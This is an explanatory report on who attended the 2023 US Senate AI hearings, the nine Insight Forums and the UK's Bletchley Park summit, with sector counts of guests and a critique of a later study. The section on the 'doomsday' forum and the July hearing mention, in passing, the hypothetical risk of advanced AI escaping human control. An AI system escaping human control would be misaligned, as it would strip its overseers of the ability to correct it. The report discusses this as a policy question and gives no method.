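# Who was invited to the 2023 AI hearings, forums and summits

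## What kinds of meetings were held in 2023, and what did an invitation give?

In 2023 the US Senate, the UK government and several other public bodies brought in company heads, university researchers, union officials and campaigners to advise them on artificial intelligence (AI). Unions, rights groups and others complained that the companies building AI held too many of the seats. Part of the dispute was about the agenda. A government that presents AI policy chiefly as a matter of severe or catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems (a frontier-risk framing) may end up inviting mainly the people who build or study those systems. Organisers may also have had different reasons for their choices, and the meetings varied widely in who chose the guests and what the guests could do there.

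### Why governments wanted advice

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By January 2023 more than 100 million people were using it, according to Murray, writing for the University of California. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined prominent academics in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence appears in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

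Legislators also had their own reasons for holding these meetings. At the first big Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal told colleagues that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and now faced the same choice, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer argued that Congress needed outside help because it had a long history of lawmaking on labour, health care and defence but almost none on AI, and even experts were unsure which questions policymakers should ask.

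### The terms of the dispute

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) introduction defined "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The dangers it identified were misuse, for instance by someone planning a biological or cyber attack, and loss of human control over the systems. Neither has to be an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. For example, a cyber attack on hospitals can kill people without threatening the species.

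Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions about loans or housing, surveillance of workers, and wrongful arrests after a false face match. Some worries are neither present harms nor extinction risks. For example, Blumenthal called mass job loss "perhaps the biggest nightmare", but in 2023 it was still mostly in the future.

Civil society means organisations outside government and business, such as rights groups, consumer bodies and charities. It is clearer to count trade unions separately because they bargain with employers on behalf of workers, though some writers include them in civil society.

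According to the distraction argument, focusing on catastrophic risk draws attention and resources away from present harms. Critics made similar complaints about the UK summit well before it opened. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's page *UK AI Summit* lists headlines from 29 September about criticism of the event's narrow focus. The usual reply is that governments can address both kinds of risk together. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, gave that reply when releasing the extinction statement, and in October the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Encode Justice jointly asked for US policies against both current and future harms.

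British officials gave a similar reply. They wrote that misinformation, bias and mass automation were "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country's domestic work, so the summit could concentrate on frontier AI. This is reasonable for policy as a whole, since a government can run several processes at once, but less convincing for a single meeting with a fixed number of places, where a guest who comes to discuss loss of control takes a place someone else could have had.

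### From May to December

The best-known American meetings were the AI Insight Forums, nine closed sessions that Schumer and three other senators held in autumn 2023. Miller (2023) recorded their dates, themes and participants in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* for the news site Tech Policy Press.

| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 May | A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee holds its first public hearing on rules for AI |
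| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety releases the extinction statement |
| 21 June | Schumer announces the Insight Forums |
| 25 July | The same subcommittee holds its second AI hearing |
| 12 September | The subcommittee meets again to hear from industry and experts; eight more companies join the White House's voluntary AI commitments |
| 13 September | First Insight Forum |
| 11–25 October | The UK government and four partner bodies hold official pre-summit events |
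| 24 October | Second forum: innovation |
| 30 October | President Biden issues an executive order on AI |
| 1 November | Third and fourth forums: the workforce; "high impact" uses such as finance and health. The UK's AI Safety Summit opens at Bletchley Park |
| 2 November | The summit closes |
| 8 November | Fifth and sixth forums: elections and democracy; privacy and liability |
| 29 November | Seventh forum: transparency and copyright |
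| 6 December | Eighth and ninth forums: "doomsday scenarios"; national security |

Hearings were more common than this suggests. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) counts the session of 25 July as the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year. In early September, Schumer told colleagues in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate’s First AI Insight Forum* that Senate committees had already held at least eight. The hearing of 16 May came two weeks before the extinction statement, so the statement cannot explain who testified there, but the pause letter was already almost two months old.

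### Public hearings

Nobody can testify to a Senate committee without an invitation. Committee staff look for candidates and often interview them, and the chair then usually sends a formal letter, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. Committees generally try for a range of views but may choose witnesses from one side only. If most of the minority party's members on a committee ask before the hearing ends, they can call their own witnesses on at least one day. They seldom invoke this rule formally; instead, members of the two parties usually agree on the list. Outside groups have no such right, so a union or rights group that wants to testify has to find senators willing to ask for it.

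The public can follow nearly all of what happens at a Senate hearing. Unless a committee closes the hearing, it must post a transcript or recording online within 21 business days (Heitshusen, 2017, *Senate Committee Hearings*). Witnesses file a written statement, normally at least a day ahead, give a shortened version aloud and then take questions, which some committees limit to five minutes per senator in the first round. Senators often send further written questions afterwards. Most committees rarely put witnesses under oath at hearings on legislation, but the Judiciary Committee customarily does. On 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, IBM's Christina Montgomery and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the oath before they spoke.

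People without an invitation can still write in. Blumenthal entered ten documents from eight outside senders into the record of that hearing. One sender was Ed Stackhouse, a member of the Alphabet Workers Union, which organises staff at Google's parent company. Another was the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose report takes up more than 1,200 pages of the printed volume. Such submissions become public, but their authors cannot answer senators' questions or rebut witnesses, and no senator has to read them.

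### Closed forums

Schumer designed the Insight Forums as a departure from all this. In June he argued that hearings in which each member asks questions for five minutes at a time would never produce the right policies, and he promised to invite "the top AI experts" himself, including some sceptics. Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans, organised the series with him. In his opening statement to the sixth forum, he thanked the three senators and their staffs and called a balanced group of guests "a top priority" (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*). The rule on minority witnesses covers committee hearings, so it gave nobody a right to be invited to the forums, but two of the four hosts were Republicans, so neither party depended on the other's goodwill.

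The first forum brought 22 guests to two closed sessions, and the organisers barred the press (Michigan Public, 2023). Schumer told reporters that later forums might be open to the public (Axios, 2023), but Miller describes the whole series as private. The four hosts, writing as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, later published a list of participants, links to written statements and a short summary of each forum. They credited remarks in the summaries to "participants" and "attendees", so readers can look up a guest's written statement but generally cannot tell who said what in the room.

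A guest at a forum could file a statement and argue directly with the other guests, which is difficult at a hearing. Guests' contact with senators was limited. Schumer wanted the experts to talk to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", according to VentureBeat's *Senate begins private AI meetings*. After the first forum, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that her colleagues had to sit there without asking questions.

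The audience also shrank. More than 65 senators came to the first forum, by Miller's account, but only two besides the hosts attended any part of the eighth. The fourth forum had sixteen guests and lasted two hours, which would have given each guest seven and a half minutes if no senator had spoken. Several people who were there told Tech Policy Press that the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, spoke for a notable amount of the time. Dominique Harrison, a consultant on racial equity, said she had no chance to raise her hand again about bias in banks' algorithms. An invitation to the first forum therefore offered something rather different from an invitation to the fourth, although the same official list names the guests of both.

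### The invitation-only summit

The host government decides who attends a summit. The UK government limited the Bletchley Park summit to around 100 participants to allow what officials called "a small and focused discussion". They planned to invite a small number of countries, along with academics, companies and civil society representatives who had already done some thinking about frontier AI. Other people could put questions to officials on social media or take part in the October events, which the government ran with the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK and the Alan Turing Institute.

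The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme scheduled eight roundtables for guests on the first day, four on risks and four on what developers, governments and scientists should do. One of the risk roundtables covered election disruption, bias and global inequality, so the agenda included some present harms, contrary to what the introduction implied. The public could watch the keynote speeches on a livestream, but the government promised to publish only the conclusions of each roundtable.

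On the second day, the Prime Minister met a small group of governments, companies and experts, while the Technology Secretary met her foreign counterparts to agree next steps. The summit therefore had two grades of invitation, and only the higher one admitted a company or an expert to the Prime Minister's meeting. Only governments negotiated the summit's joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* page describes as "agreed by countries". A rights group or a company at a roundtable could try to persuade a delegation, but it had no vote on the wording.

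### Standing expert panels

Some governments also have advisory panels that last for years. In the United States, the National AI Advisory Committee has advised the President and the National AI Initiative Office since 2022. The Secretary of Commerce appoints its members, and US law generally requires such committees to meet in public. Members draft and adopt recommendations in the committee's name, but these are not law and the government can ignore them. Some people took part in more than one kind of meeting. Montgomery, IBM's privacy chief, was a member of this committee when she testified on 16 May, so she had two channels to the federal government before the forums began.

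### Counting guests by sector

Most complaints about the guest lists are based on a sector count, which groups participants by type of employer. The totals depend on how the counter classifies people who have more than one employer.

Zachary Lipton attended the sixth forum, on privacy and liability. In his written statement for the forum, *Focusing the AI Policy Conversation*, Lipton (2023) introduces himself as an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and chief scientific officer of Abridge, a company that uses AI to draft doctors' notes, and says he prepared the document in a personal capacity. The working group listed him only under Abridge, while Miller gave both posts but mistakenly called him Abridge's chief executive. The official list gives a university post for only one of the other fifteen participants, the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman. Counting Lipton under academia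 instead of industry therefore raises the number of academics at that forum from one to two.

The errors may not all be in the same direction. Michèle Flournoy, a guest at the ninth forum, was managing partner of the consultancy WestExec Advisors and also chaired a think tank, the Center for a New American Security. Miller listed the consultancy first. The senators named only the think tank, so she is not counted under business.

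The size of a whole category can also depend on how guests are classified. Of the 108 people at the first six forums, Miller counted 44 from industry, nearly forty from civil society and fourteen from academia. Miller's civil society category includes think tanks and unions, and by Miller's count ten union representatives had attended by then. If all ten are in that category, removing them leaves fewer than thirty people, or about two-thirds of the industry figure. A tally may also leave out some guests. Miller's breakdown of the fourth forum adds up to fourteen people, but the list of attendees has sixteen.

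## Who attended the US Senate's nine AI Insight Forums?

The fullest record of the guests is an appendix to the policy roadmap that the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published in May 2024. It has 174 entries, nearly all with a job title and an employer, but it does not sort them by sector. The table below assigns each entry to the sector of the first civilian organisation that the senators named for that person, even if the person had already left it.

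"Companies and investors" covers all businesses, including consultancies and law firms. Civil society covers rights groups, charities, non-profit research groups and think tanks, including university policy centres. Academia covers universities, their laboratories and the Institute for Advanced Study. The last column covers eleven people from trade and professional associations and six from public life: two state officials, the head of the state election directors' association, a former senator, a former head of Los Alamos National Laboratory and a retired colonel.

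| Forum | Date (2023) | Theme | Listed | Companies and investors | Unions | Civil society | Academia | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Opening forum | 31 | 16 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses | 16 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
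| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 December | Long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | | 174 | 68 | 16 | 53 | 20 | 17 |

Companies and investors make up 39 per cent of the entries. Nine of the eleven association guests represented businesses, such as film studios and aerospace firms, and including them raises the share to 44 per cent. Unions make up 9 per cent, and almost a third of their entries come from the workforce forum.

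The AI developers most prominent in the news (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft) account for only 17 of the 68 company entries, nine of them from the first forum. The other entries include Mastercard, Spotify, the dating-app company Match Group and several defence contractors.

Some attendees could reasonably count under a different category. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, counts twice under civil society because the senators listed only the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security that he chairs, as his affiliation. Five people worked at policy centres with university ties, and moving them to academia would raise its total from 20 to 25. SeedAI counts under civil society because it is a non-profit, although Miller calls it a company.

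### Where the official list and the tracker disagree

Miller's tracker lists 22 people at the first forum, while the official list has 31. All nine extra people came from organisations that already had another guest there. Microsoft, for example, had its president Brad Smith as well as its chief executive Satya Nadella, and Meta had Nick Clegg as well as Mark Zuckerberg. Axios reported that Schumer asked guests who planned to leave before the afternoon session to have a high-ranking deputy present. The nine were probably those deputies. None of them is among the 22 names VentureBeat published before the event.

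For the other eight forums, the two records list the same number of guests, 143 in all, but differ on two names. At the fourth forum, Miller lists Janelle Jones for the Service Employees International Union, while the senators list Alvin Velazquez. At the sixth, Miller lists Linda Lipsen for the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, while the senators list Sean Domnick. These differences may reflect late substitutions and do not affect the sector count.

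The records also differ on how many people came back. Miller describes Schmidt as one of only two speakers to have attended more than one forum, but the official list shows five:

- Alex Karp, the head of the data-analysis company Palantir, at the first and ninth
- Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association, at the first and ninth
- Schmidt, at the first and ninth
- Ylli Bajraktari, who runs Schmidt's think tank, at the first and second
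- Amanda Ballantyne of the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, at the second and eighth

The 174 entries therefore represent 169 people. Bajraktari was one of the nine extra guests at the first forum, which is why the tracker missed that repeat, but the other four appear twice even when the deputies are excluded. Four of the five work in or around defence, so the senators gave second invitations mainly to national security figures rather than to the heads of AI laboratories.

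Miller's tally of the 108 people at the first six forums includes 44 from industry, nearly forty from civil society and fourteen from academia. About ten others, including two state officials, fall outside these groups. Without the deputies, the table's rule gives similar totals for industry (39 people from companies and four from business associations) and academia (fifteen). It gives 45 for civil society and unions together, somewhat more than Miller's figure.

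After the seventh forum, Miller counted thirteen union representatives among 127 attendees, but the official list has fourteen. The missing one may be the service employees union's representative at the fourth forum, since Miller's breakdown of that forum left out two people.

### What the senators said they were looking for

Schumer described the selection on the opening morning, in *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*. He told the guests that Congress needed both AI developers and sceptics. Some sceptics were to come from outside the industry, "like those from labor and civil rights communities", and others from inside it, with the technical experience to say what changes might be needed. He called "balance" one of the watchwords of the series.

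The roadmap stated more formally that the four hosts wanted each forum to include developers, deployers and users of AI, from start-ups to established companies. They also wanted suppliers of the hardware and software that AI depends on, along with academics, think tanks, unions and civil rights groups. The hosts published this text after the forums were over, so it could partly describe who ended up attending, but it matches what Schumer said in September.

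These aims specify types of organisation, not people, and they set no quotas and reserve no seats for specialists in catastrophic risk. The forums met them unevenly. No union had a guest at the elections forum, and nobody at the national security forum counts as an academic under the table's rule. The only chip makers on the list are Nvidia, at the first forum, and Micron, at the second.

### The first forum

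Half of the 22 main guests on 13 September came from companies, including the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and IBM. Miller put the share from high-profile technology companies at around 60 per cent, which is hard to reach without also counting the associations for film studios and aerospace companies. Three union presidents attended: Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Meredith Stiehm of the Writers Guild. Civil rights groups sent Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Janet Murguía of UnidosUS, a Latino organisation.

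Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) report in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others about whether to regulate AI* that each guest spoke for three minutes on a topic of their choice, and then Schumer and Rounds led a discussion. If everyone kept to time, the companies spoke for 33 minutes in total, the unions for nine, and the only academic for three.

Elon Musk and Schmidt raised existential risks. Zuckerberg talked about open-source models and Bill Gates about feeding the hungry. IBM's Arvind Krishna opposed the licensing rules that some other companies wanted. Company heads therefore did not all take the same position on catastrophic risk, and they discussed other subjects too. The academic was Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who had studied algorithmic bias and tried to draw attention to harms already happening. When Schumer asked whether government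 had a role in regulating AI, everyone raised a hand, but the question was broad enough for people to agree without accepting any particular rule.

The guests themselves disagreed about the guest list. Raji thought the organisers had taken "a lot of care" to make the conversation as balanced as it could be. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* quoted a post that Clément Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, wrote before the event, saying that the list "might not be the most representative and inclusive". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, who was not a guest, estimated the combined wealth of the room at $550 billion and doubted that such a group could represent the public. A few billionaires account for nearly all of that sum, so it is a poor guide to how many seats each side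 had, but it gives an idea of the guests' power outside the room.

A week later Todd Young, one of the Republican hosts, told Axios (2023) that future forums would still have some well-known names but were "not going to be like the first one". Later forums did have far fewer chief executives of the largest technology companies, and none had more than nine people from companies and investors.

### The argument about closed doors

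The official notice encouraged all senators to attend and listen but stated that the format would not let them make remarks or question the speakers, Axios (2023) reported. The four hosts asked the questions. Other senators could submit written questions, according to an unofficial copy of NBC News' *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*.

Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on Schumer's leadership team, objected to the secrecy and the ban on questions. Warren said in the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023) that if technology billionaires wanted to lobby for rules that protected their near-monopolies, they could do it in public. She was willing to hear from executives at a hearing, where some witnesses take an oath and senators can "ask them tough questions". After attending the morning session, Warren told Raw Story that it set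 a "terrible precedent" and that senators had learned nothing about where their colleagues stood, because there had been "no interaction".

Several Republicans agreed. Josh Hawley stayed away and called the event a "giant cocktail party for big tech". John Thune, the second-ranking Republican, thought it inefficient to hold the meeting while committees were already drafting bills. Cynthia Lummis guessed that the ban on questions was a courtesy to the famous guests, "so that they would not get challenged", but found the session surprisingly useful.

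Schumer replied that the Senate needed to hear from experts in a highly technical field, and he compared the forums to the process behind the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that funded US chip manufacturing (Confino, 2023, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*). Young challenged Warren and Hawley to name anyone who should have been invited but was not. Rounds pointed out that the guests competed with one another and held different views. Bernie Sanders, usually an ally of Warren's on corporate power, saw nothing wrong with "having a dialogue and listening".

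These are good reasons for meeting company heads, which Warren had not opposed, but they do not explain why the public was excluded. According to NBC, Rounds said that closing the doors would prevent "grandstanding" for the cameras and make lawmakers comfortable asking about a subject they might not know well. The first reason is plausible, but the second fits badly with a format in which most senators could not ask questions aloud.

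Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who later attended the second forum, told VentureBeat that the choice was a trade-off, because people can be more direct in private but nobody can hold them to what they said. Schumer described the guests' exchanges as "unvarnished" in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight Forum*. Outsiders would find this difficult to check for any of the nine forums, and hardest for the first, where the most powerful guests spoke. The senators' appendix links to written statements from the later forums but to none from that one.

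Most senators stopped attending as the series went on, so the ban on questions affected fewer of them. VentureBeat later reported that about 20 senators, including the hosts, attended some of the second forum. Miller lists eleven senators besides the hosts for the two forums of 8 November, and five for the seventh forum. By then, most of the listeners were staff.

### The workforce forum

The workforce forum, held on the morning of 1 November, had the highest share of union guests. Five of the fifteen participants came from unions, representing communications workers, electricians, nurses, hotel and restaurant staff, and food and retail workers. Microsoft, Accenture, Mastercard and the job site Indeed sent one person each. The rest were three academics and one person from each of three think tanks, which ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative American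 Enterprise Institute.

Bonnie Castillo, the executive director of National Nurses United, argued that hospitals had for years used algorithms to override nurses' judgment and cut costs. Castillo wanted employers to be required to show that such tools were safe and fair before using them, and nurses to have a legal right to bargain over AI. Claude Cummings Jr. of the Communications Workers of America called for a ban on abusive workplace surveillance and a right to appeal automated decisions to a human. TechNet, a lobby group whose members include Accenture, Indeed and Mastercard, stressed growth and productivity instead.

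Unions held a large share of the seats because the organisers had made work the subject. In the official summary, "many participants" favoured training workers to use AI, and "some" thought employers should consult workers about it. The summary does not mention collective bargaining, although at least two of the five unions had made it a central demand.

### The "doomsday" forum

The eighth forum was the only one devoted to catastrophic risk. Schumer's office called it "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", and the roadmap later listed it under the milder title "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

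Several of the seventeen guests had publicly warned of disaster. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, two of the best-known researchers in AI, had been lead signatories of the pause letter in March. Malo Bourgon ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long studied how advanced AI might escape human control. Guests had to keep their written statements to five pages. In his, *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that humanity should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general systems.

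Others thought such fears exaggerated. Andrew Ng, who runs the investment firm AI Fund, dismissed "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" in his written statement (Ng, 2023, *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*). *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, by Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, urged policymakers to stay clear-eyed about grand and uncertain claims. Janet Haven of the research group Data & Society, the data scientist Renée Cummings and the AFL-CIO's Ballantyne also attended. OpenAI sent Aleksander Mądry and Anthropic sent Jared Kaplan. The theme of catastrophic risk therefore did not limit the guest list to people who believed in it.

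The eighth forum had an hour on risks and an hour on solutions. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement Eighth AI Insight Forum*, Schumer (2023) asked whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen, or could surpass even the smartest humans. The aim was to discuss these possibilities "in concrete and sober terms" without causing panic. Schumer also asked the guests to find new comparisons, since he considered AI more dangerous than electricity but, in most uses, less dangerous than nuclear power.

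Schumer then gave each guest thirty seconds or less to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)". The first is slang for the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, will be disastrous for humanity. One participant found the exercise "kind of surreal", and the answers were "all over the place", according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). Some guests declined to give a number, and Schumer would not reveal one either.

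Bourgon's figure was in double digits, but Bourgon told Miller that the number hardly mattered, since a coin flip and Russian roulette are both unacceptable odds. Omaar considered the risk comparable to other unproven dangers, such as physicists making a black hole in a particle accelerator. Russell rejected the question, arguing that the outcome depends on what people decide to do, unlike the weather in a forecast.

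Russell also said that a number of guests had put their p(doom) at zero, and that this "coincided almost perfectly with the people who have a financial interest in the matter", meaning those who worked for or invested in AI companies. Russell was "a little surprised" that the senators had invited people with a vested interest in denying extreme risk to a discussion of it.

This is one participant's recollection of a private meeting, and Miller does not list all the answers. Seven of the seventeen guests came from companies and investment firms. Two of them, Mądry and Kaplan, worked for laboratories whose chief executives had signed the extinction statement in May, so it would be surprising if both had answered zero. Even if the match was close, money may have shaped what people believed, as Russell thought, or people who already saw no danger may have been readier to work for AI companies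 and invest in them. Without these guests, the senators would have heard much less from people who doubted the premise of the meeting.

According to Omaar, the group also discussed whether alarm about AI was sincere or served other ends, such as regulatory capture, in which rules come to benefit the industry they are meant to govern. On this theory, a company like OpenAI might welcome strict rules because they would keep competitors out. Other attendees told Miller that the group quickly dismissed the idea.

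Participants also discussed present harms. Okezue Bell, the president of the civil society group Fidutam, said that the most contentious issue was whether AGI should be the main worry, not whether it was possible. Fidutam argued that discrimination and disinformation could "snowball" into much larger dangers. According to the official summary, several participants said that work on short-term harms would provide a better basis for dealing with long-term ones.

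Russell wanted more time for solutions. He argued that people are entitled to be sceptical about the risk of AGI only if they know how to control it, and nobody in the room claimed to know. A sceptic could answer that there is no need to solve a problem that may never arise. That disagreement depends on how likely AGI is and how soon it might come. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reports that the guests disagreed most about these questions.

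Schumer told reporters that some guests had been less alarmed than expected. But in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement Eighth AI Insight Forum*, Schumer (2023) said participants agreed that research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) was "key to decreasing existential risk". According to the more cautious official summary, participants "varied substantially" in their level of concern and mostly agreed that more research was needed.

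### The national security forum

The senators discussed defence that afternoon. In *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks Ninth AI Insight Forum*, Schumer (2023) promised a "diverse panel", with experts on labour and civil rights as well as the defence industry and China. Miller thought the panel was perhaps the least balanced of the nine.

Companies and investors had nine of the 21 places at the ninth forum, a smaller share than their eight of 16 at the fourth, on high-impact uses. But the fourth forum's company guests included Cathy O'Neil, whose firm audits algorithms, and Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, who wanted rules that protected individuals as well as corporations. Most of the companies at the ninth sold technology or services to the military, among them Palantir, Anduril, Shield AI and Booz Allen Hamilton. Five of the seven people listed under civil society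 worked for think tanks that specialise in security or technology policy. Only Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice came from groups that defend civil liberties. The only labour representative was Matthew Biggs, who leads a union of professional and technical engineers.

Schumer questioned Schmidt first. Schmidt and most of the technology companies asked for more government money to speed up military AI. Firms also wanted the Pentagon to become a better customer, according to Michèle Flournoy, a former senior defence official who attended. Karp told Axios afterwards that AI should get one per cent of the Pentagon's budget. When guests urged the government to "make big bets on AI", Biggs reminded them that this meant billions of dollars of taxpayers' money and called for strict oversight of the spending.

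In their written statements, the two civil liberties groups warned that rules for AI in the rest of government often exempted the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Toomey argued that Congress should close that gap before flawed systems became entrenched. Miller said there was little discussion of whether to expand military AI at all, or of the dangers of doing so, although Flournoy said that responsible use was in the background throughout.

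In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks Ninth AI Insight Forum*, Schumer (2023) named "robust investments to grow the defense AI industry" as a point of consensus. The official summary also reports agreement on investment but does not mention the exemptions.

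## Who testified at public hearings and sat on other expert panels?

Congressional committees continued to question witnesses about AI in public while the Insight Forums met in private. The best-known hearings of 2023 were three on "Oversight of A.I.", each with three witnesses, held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee under its Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley.

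| Date (2023) | Company executives | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM) | Gary Marcus (New York University, emeritus) |
| 25 July | Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley) |
| 12 September | William Dally (Nvidia), Brad Smith (Microsoft) | Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) |

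Five of the nine were company executives and four were academics. None came from a union or a rights group, and Montgomery was the only woman. Marcus could be counted in either group, because Blumenthal introduced him as both a scientist and an entrepreneur who had founded AI companies. Counting him under industry would make the split six to three.

### What the Judiciary senators wanted to hear about

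According to the Senate Judiciary Committee record, Blumenthal said he invited Altman because Altman had been "very constructive in calling attention to the pitfalls as well as the promise". The pitfalls Blumenthal listed that morning were mostly present harms, including disinformation, housing discrimination and the harassment of women. For later hearings he planned to invite "other industry leaders", along with experts and academics, and he hoped the public would take part. He did not mention unions or rights groups.

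The July hearing focused most on catastrophe. In his opening remarks, Blumenthal spoke of machines that escape control, engineered viruses and "potentially even human extinction", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript. But only one executive testified, fewer than at either of the other two hearings, which does not fit the idea that talk of extinction fills a panel with company heads.

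The subject of the hearing may have affected the choice of academics more than the number of executives. Bengio and Russell had both signed the pause letter. Academics who study hiring discrimination or workplace surveillance would have told the senators about quite different problems. Amodei's written statement covered bias, privacy and misinformation, but he used his speaking time mainly to warn that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks.

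The executives who testified in September took a different position on the most extreme risks. Dally told the subcommittee that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "is science fiction, not reality", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee record. At the same hearing, Smith called for licences for advanced models and an emergency brake on any AI that controls a power grid or water supply. A count of witnesses by sector groups the two men together despite these differences.

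Senators Blumenthal and Hawley did not call anyone who represented workers to their three hearings, although work came up at all of them. Blumenthal raised the prospect of mass unemployment each time. In July, Hawley put workers first on his list of priorities for legislation. He also entered into the July record its only outside document, a newspaper article about the toll on the people who clean up ChatGPT's output.

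Attendance by senators also varied, with thirteen present in May, five in July and seven in September. Many senators were flying back to Washington on the day of the July hearing, so the low turnout may not reflect their interest in the subject.

### Leach's study of the hearings

The subcommittee held three more hearings under the same title in 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed all six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by sector, such as the technology industry, academia or government. She then grouped passages of testimony, most about three lines long, into themes and looked for beliefs that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated.

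Leach found three beliefs about AI. The first is that AI will bring tremendous benefits, such as cures for cancer, which makes its harms seem worth bearing. The second is that its development is inevitable, so trying to slow it is pointless. The third, which she calls "AI nationalism", is that American companies building AI advance the country's values and help it compete with China. In her view, these beliefs made light regulation look sensible and drew attention away from present harms.

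Leach gives two different totals. She writes in her methods section that 21 people testified, but in her discussion that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants". The official lists add up to 21. After the nine witnesses of 2023, the Senate Judiciary Committee lists four for a January 2024 hearing on journalism and four for each of the last two hearings, on election deepfakes and on the views of industry insiders. Leaving out whole hearings would not explain the figure of sixteen, because no combination of the three-witness and four-witness hearings in this series adds up to it.

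The industry share also depends on who is counted as industry. Leach's appendix lists eight of the 21 under the technology industry alone. Another three, including Marcus and Bengio, have a second label such as academia, and two more had left the industry. The share is therefore 38 per cent on the narrowest count and 62 per cent on the widest. The widest count is close to Leach's ten of sixteen, but it includes William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, and Helen Toner, whom she classes as an academic formerly in the industry, and people who have left a company may well be its critics. The narrow count does not support her description of the participants as "overwhelmingly" from the technology industry, though no union had a witness at any of the six hearings.

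Her evidence that senators took these beliefs from industry is weaker than her evidence that they shared them. One of her examples is Senator Dick Durbin's remark that AI's positive potential "is enormous", but he made it in his opening statement on 16 May, before any witness had spoken. She also quotes both Dally and Senator Cory Booker saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle, but Booker said it in May and Dally in September. Companies may still have shaped these beliefs through lobbying, the press or the written statements that senators receive in advance, so the hearings alone cannot show where the beliefs came from.

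By September Blumenthal and Hawley had published a framework with licences for high-risk AI development, an independent oversight body and liability for companies whose products violate civil rights, so the senators did not simply accept the case for light rules. Leach's point about the option of slowing down has better support. In July Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", although two of the three witnesses at the hearing had called for one.

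Companies may have influenced these senators through the three shared beliefs Leach found, which were economic promise, inevitability and competition with China. None of these is about catastrophe, so an industry-heavy witness list could have had the effects she describes without any frontier-risk framing.

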